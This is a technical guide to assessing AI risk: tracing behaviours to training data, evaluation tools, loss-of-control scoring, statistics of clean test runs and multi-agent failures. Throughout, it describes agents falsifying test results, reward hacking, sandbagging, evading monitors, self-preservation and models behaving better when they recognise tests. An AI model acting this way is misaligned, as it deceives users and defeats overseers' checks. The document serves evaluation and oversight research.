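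Held-out situations should range from close to training to far from it: another exploit in the same environment, another kind of coding task, a report on something other than code, and a chance to do harm that no reward encouraged. The assessor should report the rate of misbehaviour separately for each, because an average would hide the difference between an agent that cheats on code and one that sabotages its monitors, which lead to different harms. If an agent commits no sabotage in 300 trials, its true rate could still be up to about 1% at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a year could cause about 100 incidents, if the trials resemble its work.

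As with training data, using many test questions does not make up for having few training runs when the assessor fills in the confidence entry. If the developer fixes the grader partway through a run, the assessor should open a new record and keep the old one, because the agent may retain what it learned under the flawed reward.

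## Tracing a behaviour back to its source

The assessments so far have run forwards, from a dataset or a reward to the behaviour it might produce, but investigators often have to work backwards. If customers report that the coding agent is falsifying test results, the developer needs to know at which stage of training the behaviour appeared and which examples or rewards produced it. A Bayesian network can rank the possible causes by probability, but someone still has to supply the evidence that distinguishes them.

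Here, an input causes a behaviour if the behaviour would have been rarer without it. One behaviour can have several causes. For instance, a few examples of falsified results might teach a model to falsify results, and a flawed reward might then make it do so often. The only way to measure an input's effect directly is to retrain the model without it. Retraining is expensive, so investigators first narrow the search with cheaper methods.

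| Method | What it needs | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the behaviour by version and context | Records of use, or access to old versions | The version and setting in which it appears |
| Scoring fixed outputs | Checkpoints from each stage | The stage at which the model's preferences changed |
| Training-data attribution | The training data, the network's parameters and much computing | Examples that may have contributed |
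| Comparing internals | Checkpoints from before and after a stage | Changes in behaviour, including unexpected ones |
| Screening with activation directions | One model's internals and the data | Examples or sources that push towards a trait |
| Retraining | Data, training code, an earlier checkpoint and computing | Whether the suspected input matters, and how much |

### Frequency by version and context

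The investigator first counts how often the behaviour occurs in each version of the model, broken down by type of task, instructions and tools. If the behaviour jumps in frequency between two versions, the search can be limited to what the developer changed between them. If it occurs mostly in one setting, the data and rewards for that setting are the most likely sources.

Counts from ordinary use can mislead, because the mix of tasks can change between versions. Suppose two versions of the coding agent both falsify results in 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If customers give the old version 25% hard tasks and the new one 50%, the overall rate rises from 2% to 3%, although the new version is no more likely to falsify results on either kind of task. Running both versions on the same tasks removes this problem.

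The investigator also has to test the right contexts. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes a fault in Olmo 2. The model refuses harmful requests on their own but complies with some when a harmless formatting instruction is added. On 120 such requests, with 100 answers to each, the 7-billion-parameter version complied 7.63% of the time. The checkpoint from before preference optimisation almost never did. Safety tests usually present harmful requests alone, so they miss this behaviour.

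### Scoring the same outputs under each checkpoint

If the developer has kept a checkpoint from each stage, the investigator can test them all. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* for a fault in summarising. When a document makes a claim that conflicts with what a model has learned, the model may soften, correct or reverse the claim in its summary without telling the reader.

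Their test has 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair share the same text except for the central claim, which agrees with the model's beliefs in one and conflicts with them in the other. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure is a difference between two rates:

faithfulness gap = % faithful when the claim agrees − % faithful when it conflicts

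The table gives the gap in percentage points for four models with published checkpoints. Tulu 3 is an openly published post-training process, applied here to Llama base models.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
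| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

In all four models, the gap grew most between supervised fine-tuning and the end of preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning then narrowed it in two models and barely changed it in the other two. The fault also became harder to notice. On safety-related documents, the larger Tulu model reversed the claim in 6% of its summaries before preference optimisation and in 47% afterwards. Summaries that only hedged rose from 2% to 5%.

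Checkpoints also differ in how well they write and follow instructions, which affects such counts. A base model may not produce a usable summary at all. Zahraei and colleagues therefore also scored one fixed set of summaries under every checkpoint. The final version of the smaller Olmo 3 model wrote 128 summaries of each document, and the researchers kept the documents that had at least one faithful and one unfaithful summary. They then calculated a score for each summary under the base, supervised, preference-optimised and reinforcement-trained models:

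score = [log P(summary given the document) − log P(summary alone)] / number of tokens

The subtraction removes the credit a summary would get for being plausible text regardless of the document. For example, suppose two summaries each have 50 tokens. The faithful one has a log-probability of −40 given the document and −90 without it, so it scores 1.0. The unfaithful one has −45 and −85, so it scores 0.8, and this checkpoint therefore favours the faithful summary.

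At every stage, the faithful summary scored higher in more than half of the pairs. On safety-related documents, however, this share fell sharply at preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of the fall. The final model favoured faithful summaries less often than the base model on these documents, but more often on the others. Both measures therefore suggest that the main change appeared at preference optimisation.

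The developer of the coding agent could do the same with a set of honest and false reports about the same failed tests. The method may miss the kinds of mistake that earlier checkpoints made, because it uses only the final model's outputs. A model can also favour faithful answers in most comparisons and still write many unfaithful ones.

Knowing which training stage produced a behaviour doesn't identify the cause within that stage. Preference optimisation combines an algorithm with a set of preferences, and Zahraei and colleagues point out that another algorithm applied to the same preferences might have had the same effect. Separating the two would require training matched models with different algorithms on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage, had already produced between 13% and 59% of the final gap in these models.

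Outsiders can trace a behaviour to its source only in open models such as Olmo 3. They can use the published checkpoints to find the training stage where the behaviour arose, then search the published data from that stage for the cause.

### Attributing a behaviour to training examples

In principle, an investigator could find the responsible examples by leaving out each one in turn and retraining. The preference data for Olmo 2 contain 378,341 pairs of answers, so this would take 378,341 training runs. A method called datamodels reduces the number to thousands by training on random subsets of the data and fitting a formula that predicts the behaviour from the subset. Thousands of runs are still far too expensive for a large model.

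Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, or prediction error. If one example z gets a little more weight, the best parameters shift slightly, and so does any behaviour φ that depends on them. For the coding agent, φ could be the log-probability of a particular false report. The rate of change is:

influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

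Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, which gives the change in that loss for a small change in each parameter. ∇φ(θ) is the corresponding gradient for the behaviour. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters change. In directions where it curves sharply, one example can't move the parameters far, because that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data.

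Suppose a model has a single parameter, H is 2, the gradient of the loss is −0.4 and the gradient of the behaviour is 3. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. If the example is one of 1,000, removing it lowers its weight by 1/1,000, so the log-probability of the false report should fall by 0.0006.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it or drop it:

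- EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent of one another and describes each layer's share of H with much smaller matrices.
- TracIn leaves H out. It multiplies the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the behaviour, and adds up the results over several checkpoints.
- TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and combines the results from several models.
- LESS adapts gradient comparison to instruction data and to Adam, a common training algorithm.

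These estimates can be wrong. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change is small, but real training often violates both assumptions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) adds evidence that, in language models, the estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the examples.

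Influence functions also tend to favour examples that share wording with the output under investigation. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) examined a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and food among the top topics. They then replaced φ with the network's activity along a direction associated with malice, and the top topics became oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which fit the behaviour much better.

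Different attribution methods often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models or shared words. Agreement between these families was low and depended on the task. An investigator should therefore run methods from at least two families and treat their rankings as lists of possible sources. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) goes further by checking its attributions against models retrained from scratch, and reports strong agreement.

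A simpler approach is to search the training data for the output's exact words. Das, Jain and Chadha (2025), in *TRACE*, built a system called TraceAlign that looks for passages of an unsafe answer in an index of unsafe training documents. It discards passages that occur often in the index, since those are probably stock phrases, and gives the rest a "Belief Conflict Index":

index = −Σ log P(token)

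P(token) is the token's frequency in the training data, so the index measures how rare the words are and how long the passage is, not whether the passage conflicts with anything. Five harmless words that each make up one token in 10,000 would score about 46, well above the threshold of 20 that Das and colleagues use for refusing an answer. An exact match also doesn't show whether the model would have written the passage without that document.

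Defences built on TraceAlign cut Olmo 2's unsafe answers from 41.8% to 6.2% on Das and colleagues' own benchmark. A filter can block unsafe answers this well without identifying their cause. Word matching would also miss subliminal learning, where the data that pass on a trait contain no sign of it.

### Comparing a model's internals before and after training

As a network processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. Many traits seem to correspond to directions in these numbers, so that activations shift one way when the text is flattering, for instance, and another way when it is hostile. Xiao and Aranguri used this to compare Olmo 2 before and after preference optimisation. They took a prompt that the two checkpoints answered differently, ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint, and subtracted the average activations:

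behaviour direction = activations for the new answer − activations for the old answer

They did the same for each pair of answers in the preference data:

example direction = activations for the preferred answer − activations for the rejected answer

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. An example with a high similarity probably pushed the model towards the new behaviour.

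An investigator can use this method without knowing what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri compared 350 real user prompts with 350 preference pairs and grouped the results. One group of prompts showed that the model had learned to put section titles in bold, and another that it had started giving longer replies to short greetings. A third contained harmful requests that the later checkpoint obeyed, which led them to the fault with formatting instructions. The matching preference pairs were mislabelled, with the answer that complied with a harmful request marked as better than the one that refused. A person still has to interpret each group.

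Such comparisons may look more reliable in the laboratory than they are in practice. Xiao and Aranguri cite Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong, easily read traces in a model's activations. A method tested only on models that researchers narrowly fine-tuned to misbehave may do worse on ordinary training, where many changes happen at once.

In Gemma 3, a Google model, Zahraei and colleagues found a direction that separates reporting a source from distancing oneself from it. Removing that direction from the activations restored faithful summaries in 11 of 12 hand-selected cases. This is causal evidence about how the network produces unfaithful summaries, but finding a direction doesn't show which training data produced it.

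### Screening data with activation directions

Once investigators have a direction for an unwanted trait, they can score any training example against it, even before training. The score that takes the least compute, which Kowal and colleagues call a vector filter, measures how far the example's activations lie along the direction. A more careful score, projection difference, first subtracts the activations for the answer the model would have given by itself, since training on an example that resembles what the model already writes will hardly change the model.

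In a test on 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142 seconds and influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. Xiao and Aranguri found a similar saving when they ranked all 378,341 pairs for Olmo 2. They estimate the cost at $30 with an activation direction, $320 with gradients and $500 with a language model as judge.

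The fast scores can work well. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on a public set of human-written conversations, a small share of which were toxic. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's score for malicious answers rose from about 0.5 to 2.3, while its score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67. When they trained instead on the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, but its score for malicious answers was 0.8.

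Vector filters are less reliable when the harmful data look nothing like the harm they cause. In another experiment, half of the training examples were mathematics answers with deliberate mistakes, which made the model somewhat malicious in general. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the faulty answers, and the slower gradient methods did better. For the coding agent, a direction for dishonesty might identify false reports in the training data but miss careless code that leads to the same habit.

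### Retraining without the suspected cause

To test a suspected input properly, the developer runs the same kind of controlled training comparison as for a doubtful data source, but starts from the checkpoint before the stage that used the input and removes or corrects only that input. In a control run, the developer removes the same amount of data at random, because training on less data might also change the behaviour.

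Xiao and Aranguri did this for the fault in Olmo 2. They removed the pairs that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how often it complied with the harmful requests. When they removed no pairs, the rate was 7.63%.

| Basis for choosing the pairs | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
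| Activation direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Toxicity ratings from a language model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that matched the activation direction, about 8% of the data, cut the rate by more than half, while removing pairs at random had little effect. This is strong evidence that those pairs, as a group, were a cause of the fault, but it doesn't show that each pair contributed. The rates in the random row differ by up to 1.5 points, which gives some indication of how much results vary between training runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

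Correcting the 30,000 pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered the rate further, to 1.66%. But doing the same to 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, perhaps because so many wrong labels weaken preference training as a whole. Almost half of the improvement may therefore not have depended on which pairs were swapped.

Twenty language models had written the answers in the preference data, and a few of them supplied far more than their share of the suspect pairs, a pattern that single examples didn't reveal. Removing all data from the four models ranked worst by one version of the activation method cut the rate to 1.17%. The developer could then check those four models before using their answers again.

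Zahraei and colleagues tested whether safety training makes summaries unfaithful. They trained a Llama base model with supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation on the full Tulu 3 data, then repeated both stages without the safety-related examples. Removing those examples reduced the gap from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety-related documents, but only from 21.8 to 20.2 on all documents, because the gap widened on factual and mathematical ones. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety-related documents, but about four-fifths of the gap on those documents remained after the safety examples were removed. Removing them was also a poor remedy because it cut the model's safety score from 80.1 to 48.4.

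Zahraei and colleagues then tried correcting the preferences. Starting from the supervised Tulu checkpoint, they repeated preference optimisation with 1,119 new pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a conflicting claim. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the original model. This shows that the choice of preferences matters, but not which of the original pairs caused the larger gap, because the new run replaced the whole preference dataset. They also didn't measure how the change affected safety or capability.

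Such a test can miss a cause when the behaviour has more than one sufficient cause. If the coding agent could have learned to falsify results from either the old task records or the flawed reward, removing only one might not stop the behaviour, and the investigator might wrongly rule out both. The developer should therefore run four versions: with both inputs, without the records, without the flawed reward, and without either.

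Pretraining takes much longer to repeat than a post-training stage, which limits how far back the developer can test. It is usually more practical to test pretraining data on a smaller model.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation of this kind on commercial models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain it. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in several answers asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find these increases especially alarming at the time.

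With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and a count by context gave the first real clue. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of the two mention rates was:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

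Responses from the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. This difference alone doesn't identify the cause, which could have been the personality's playful instructions or the kinds of questions its users asked.

OpenAI then examined the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI didn't publish how much higher the scores were.

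Comparing outputs for the same task controls for differences between tasks, but not for other differences between the outputs. An answer with a goblin in it may also be more playful, which the reward was meant to favour. Zahraei and colleagues ran into this problem with the Tulu 3 reward model. In pairs of answers they built from templates, the model scored the faithful answer higher on safety-related documents 79% of the time. This tendency disappeared with answers written by models, probably because many of the unfaithful answers were well written. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the word "goblin" by replacing it with an ordinary one and scoring the answer again.

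OpenAI applied the reward only when training with the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both settings during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower level without the instructions. It concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It also described a feedback loop in which the model's own answers, including those that mention goblins, become examples for later supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

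OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the personality was retired. Retiring it was an intervention on the deployed product, not on the training. Since Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of the goblin mentions, retiring the personality would have reduced them whatever had caused the habit.

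The evidence about training is correlational. The reward scored outputs that mentioned creatures higher, mentions rose together in both settings, and the words were present in the later data. These findings fit together well, and the explanation is probably right. But OpenAI's post describes no controlled retraining, such as a second GPT-5.4 trained from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the reward, the reused answers and other factors each contributed to the habit.

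GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when that personality was not in use. To suppress the mentions, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex which, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model. In a risk model that covers several generations, the analyst should therefore assume that a flaw can reach the next generation even after someone has noticed its effects. The analyst should also estimate how long it takes to find the cause compared with the time between training runs.

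## Testing the trained model on its own

Evidence from training tells an analyst which dispositions a model may have acquired. Tests of the finished model then show how that particular model behaves. For an agent that works alone, the risk model needs three estimates:

P(unnoticed misbehaviour in a task) = P(disposition exists) × P(agent acts on it, given that it exists) × P(nobody notices, given that it acts)

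For the coding agent, the second factor is the share of tasks in which an agent with the habit falsifies results, and the third is the share of falsified results that the reviewer misses. Tests can measure both rates. Test results inform the first factor indirectly, by raising or lowering the estimate that came from training.

### Questions, simulated tasks and audits

| Kind of test | What happens | What it yields |
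|---|---|---|
| Questions | The model answers a fixed list of questions, often by choosing between options | The share of answers that show the tendency |
| Simulated tasks | The model works with tools in an isolated copy of a workplace | The share of runs with the unwanted act, and how many of those acts a monitor missed |
| Automated audits | A second model plays the user and adapts to the replies, and a third scores the conversation | Scores with written explanations |

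A developer can easily ask a model thousands of questions, but its answers may not match its behaviour. Simulated tasks come closest to measuring the rates needed for a risk model. Audits are most useful for finding behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free, open framework for running such tests. The user supplies a dataset of prompts with marking guidance, a "solver" that obtains the model's response (anything from a single call to an agent with tools), and a scorer. The framework comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations and logs the score of every sample, along with summary figures such as the average and its standard error. A developer should read the individual samples too, because a run may fail only because the simulated environment broke.

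Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates audits of AI models. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which comes with more than 170 short descriptions of situations, called seeds. An auditor model invents the details of a seed's situation, writes the target model's instructions, simulates its tools and talks to the target for up to 30 turns. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and cites particular messages to justify each score.

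Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that its scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds give the behaviour a chance to appear. A deception score of 3 out of 10 therefore doesn't mean that the model deceives people 30% of the time. Anthropic ran each model through 181 seeds with each of two auditors, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 conversations. The 1,086 scores per model can give a false impression of precision, because they come from only 362 conversations.

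To measure a failure rate, the analyst should fix the scenario, decide in advance which score counts as a failure, and count failures over many runs. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* helps by generating scenarios and scoring criteria from a description of one behaviour.

### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, by Yao Huang and colleagues, combines many such tests into one score. It divides its three factors into 13 aspects and measures these with 29 tasks.

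| Factor | Aspects | One of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (M) | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy | Does the model give up a correct answer when the user keeps objecting? |
| Harm-enabling capability (C) | Autonomy, cyberattack skills, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Can it repair real faults in software? |
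| Monitoring evasion (E) | Situational awareness, sandbagging (hiding a capability), deception, persuasion, sabotage | Does it do worse on the same questions when told that it is under evaluation? |

Each task gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating more risk. Huang's team averaged the task scores within each aspect and the aspect scores within each factor, then multiplied the factors:

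loss-of-control score = M × C × E

A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 would have an overall score of 0.112. If any factor is zero, the overall score is zero, which reflects the assumption that loss of control requires all three. For a particular scenario, the team used only the three aspects involved in it, one from each factor.

They then tested whether the score predicts behaviour in longer simulated tasks. They designed 20 scenarios in four groups: agents extending their own abilities beyond what they are authorised to do, undermining rivals, pursuing a hidden goal, and working together to get round restrictions. In one scenario, an agent compares a conventional algorithm with an AI-based one and finds that the conventional one is better. The agent fails if it alters the results to favour the AI-based algorithm and a monitor doesn't detect the change. The scenario combines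 favouring AI, autonomy and deception.

Each scenario had 20 versions that differed only in surface details, which made 400 cases. GPT-4.1 acted as the monitor. In a separate role, it also judged whether the dangerous act had taken place, with access to the full record of the agent's actions and to the simulated environment.

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The correlation between these scores and the models' average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.57 across individual pairs of model and scenario, and ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 within the four groups of scenarios.

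Capability did not explain all the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often. Huang's team attributes this to Gemini's higher evasion score. Three Qwen models scored 18% to 33% higher on misaligned motive with step-by-step reasoning on than off.

### What the correlation can support

The scenarios and the score are based on the same aspects. A score that includes deception and autonomy should predict failures in tasks that require them, particularly when one team designed both the score and the tasks. The result suggests that short tests can indicate which models will do badly in longer ones, but it doesn't show that they would predict failures in scenarios written by someone who had never seen the list of aspects.

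Thirteen models is also a very small sample. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, and they are not fully independent, since five of them are Qwen models. The correlation of 0.57 is based on more data points, but the score then accounts for only about a third of the variation in failure rates (0.57² = 0.32). Some of the rest is due to chance, because each failure rate comes from 20 cases, so a model with a true rate of 30% could easily show 20% or 40%.

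An analyst also can't use the score as a probability of harm. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the cases, nearly twice the highest score of any model. A score of 0.17 depends on how difficult the tasks are and how the researchers chose to mark them. Some marking choices are debatable. For example, a model that asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous gets a higher curiosity score, which raises its score for misaligned motive, though most users would welcome the question.

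In some scenarios, the failure may have little to do with the model's own motives. In one published example, an agent has to analyse and destroy a piece of malware, but its instructions tell it to keep a hidden copy first. An agent that keeps the copy is obeying a harmful instruction. This is still a hazard, but a risk model should treat it as misuse or a failure to refuse, rather than as evidence of a hidden goal.

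An experiment on Qwen3.5-27B gives better evidence that motives matter. Huang's team fine-tuned the model on good examples for the three motives on which it scored above 0.3 (self-preservation, favouring AI and sycophancy), and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Training on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but lowered the model's average score on five tests of general ability from 86.2 to 83.5, while training on the three lowered it only to 85.7. Giving the monitor information about which kinds of evasion the original model was best at cut failures only to 30%. Combining this with the three-motive training cut them to 22%.

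The team acknowledge that multiplying the factors leaves their interactions unexplored, and that they observed simulations rather than real loss of control. They call for more realistic simulations and expect that the tasks will need regular updates as agents gain tools and work together more.

For a pipeline model, the individual runs are more useful than the score. Suppose an agent commits the unwanted act in 40 of 100 runs and the monitor misses ten of those. The failure rate is 10%, but the analyst should record separately how often the agent acts (40%) and how often the monitor misses the act (25%), because better training would mainly lower the first rate and a better monitor the second.

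### How much a clean record proves

As noted earlier, an agent that commits no sabotage in 300 test runs could still have a true rate of up to about 1%. The bound comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

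As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of clean runs. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%, which allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but 300 clean runs can't establish that. The developer would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million.

Evaluation software can hide this uncertainty. The usual confidence interval is the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. After 300 results of zero, the average and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends a Wilson interval for yes-or-no results because it remains reliable when rates are close to zero. For these 300 results, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 1.3%. The upper end is slightly above 1% mainly because a two-sided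 interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

The calculation also assumes that each run adds new information. If the 300 runs are 20 scenarios run 15 times each, and the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario, the developer has only 20 independent results. The upper bound is then about 14%. Statistical corrections for repeated scenarios don't help, because they estimate the overlap from variation in the results, and these results don't vary.

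Finally, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. If one real task in 100 offers an opportunity for sabotage, a million tasks include 10,000 opportunities, and a 1% failure rate on those would lead to about 100 failures. The analyst has to estimate the frequency of such opportunities from records of real use.

### Models that recognise a test

For a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test, more clean runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

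*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange came from a test suite or a live product. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

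The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

These figures depend on how researchers measure recognition. Questions that worked well for one model worked poorly for others, so Li and colleagues selected a set for each model. Among real transcripts, those written by Claude models generally seemed more like real use, whichever model was judging.

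The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider the possibility unprompted and act on it. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, assuming that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. How often models mention a test in their own reasoning gives a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during training, so a low rate at an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model.

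Recognising a test does not always change behaviour. In the experiments by Huang's team, the average score was 0.71 for situational awareness but only 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage.

Anthropic tried to make Petri's tests harder to recognise as tests by rewriting the seeds and adding a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, the changes cut stated recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Misbehaviour rates stayed broadly similar for most of the models tested. If recognition had been suppressing a great deal of misbehaviour, those rates should have risen.

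This is mildly reassuring, but there are other possible explanations. About half of the stated recognition remained, and Anthropic doesn't know how much unstated recognition changed. The rewritten seeds also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. Some clues can't be removed. For example, a test of whether an agent abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority, which may itself suggest to the agent that it is being tested.

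### Putting recognition into the risk model

The analyst can first correct the bound for recognition. Let r be the share of test runs that the model takes for tests, and d the share of real uses that it takes for tests. If it misbehaves only when it thinks the situation is real, then:

rate in use = rate in tests × (1 − d) / (1 − r)

With r at 80% and d at 30%, the multiplier is 3.5, which raises the bound from 300 clean runs from 1% to 3.5%. If the model classifies tests and real use as tests equally often, r equals d, the multiplier is 1, and the bound stays at 1%. If r is 100%, clean tests put no limit on the failure rate in use. The formula also assumes that recognition is unrelated to the opportunity to misbehave. If the opportunity itself reveals the test, the true multiplier is larger.

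The Bayesian network for the coding agent needs a new variable, K, for whether an agent with the habit recognises the developer's tests and behaves well throughout them. An arrow runs from K to T, the test result. In the earlier example, the reward had a 25% chance of being flawed. Agents trained with a flawed reward falsified results in 6.8% of tasks, and those trained with a sound one did so in 0.4%. Suppose that agents trained with a sound reward behave the same in tests as in use, and that the agent being tested completes 300 test tasks without falsifying anything.

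| Chance that an agent with the habit recognises the tests and behaves | Chance that the reward was flawed, after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 36% |

If the agent could not recognise the tests, one with the habit would have less than one chance in a billion of producing a clean record, so the tests would settle the matter. An agent trained with a sound reward has a 30% chance of completing 300 tasks without falsifying a result (0.996³⁰⁰). If the chance of recognition is also 30%, the clean record provides no information, and the estimate stays at 25%. If it is 50%, the clean record makes a flawed reward more likely.

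The developer can narrow the range for K by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test and comparing the results. The version without those signs should resemble real use as closely as possible. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* helps by auditing coding agents inside the software that customers use, with its real instructions and tools. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also suppress the activity associated with recognising tests. Several studies cited by Li and colleagues found that this changed safety-related behaviour.

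A reward-seeking model is a particular concern because it may behave well whenever it expects to be graded. If the developer can't rule out that the model recognizes tests, the analyst should calculate the result for several values of K and rely more on the training records than on the clean tests.

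## Testing groups of interacting agents

Suppose a company lets each of its customer-service agents refund up to $50 without approval, and caps refunds at $120 per customer. A customer contacts support, then billing, then cancellations, and receives $50 from each. Each agent kept to its limit, but together they exceeded the cap by $30. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents in company workflows, uses a similar case as its running example.

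No test of a single agent could reveal this failure, because no single agent commits it. A group can also be safer than its members, for instance when a reviewer catches a coding agent's mistakes. The developer has to test the group to find out which effect is larger.

### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' goals and by whether they are supposed to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. For example, two coding agents repairing the same fault might each make a change that would work on its own but breaks the other's. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two departments' agents might each reserve every test server they could need, so that neither finishes its work. In collusion, agents cooperate where they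 should compete, such as when rival shops' pricing agents keep prices high.

Agents can conflict even if each is faithful to its owner, because the owners' interests may differ. Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors, most of which can contribute to any of the three failures. The table pairs each factor with a condition a tester could vary.

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Condition to vary |
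|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent deceives or misjudges others because it knows something they don't, or the reverse | Who sees what |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the whole group's behaviour | Who can message whom; the mix of models |
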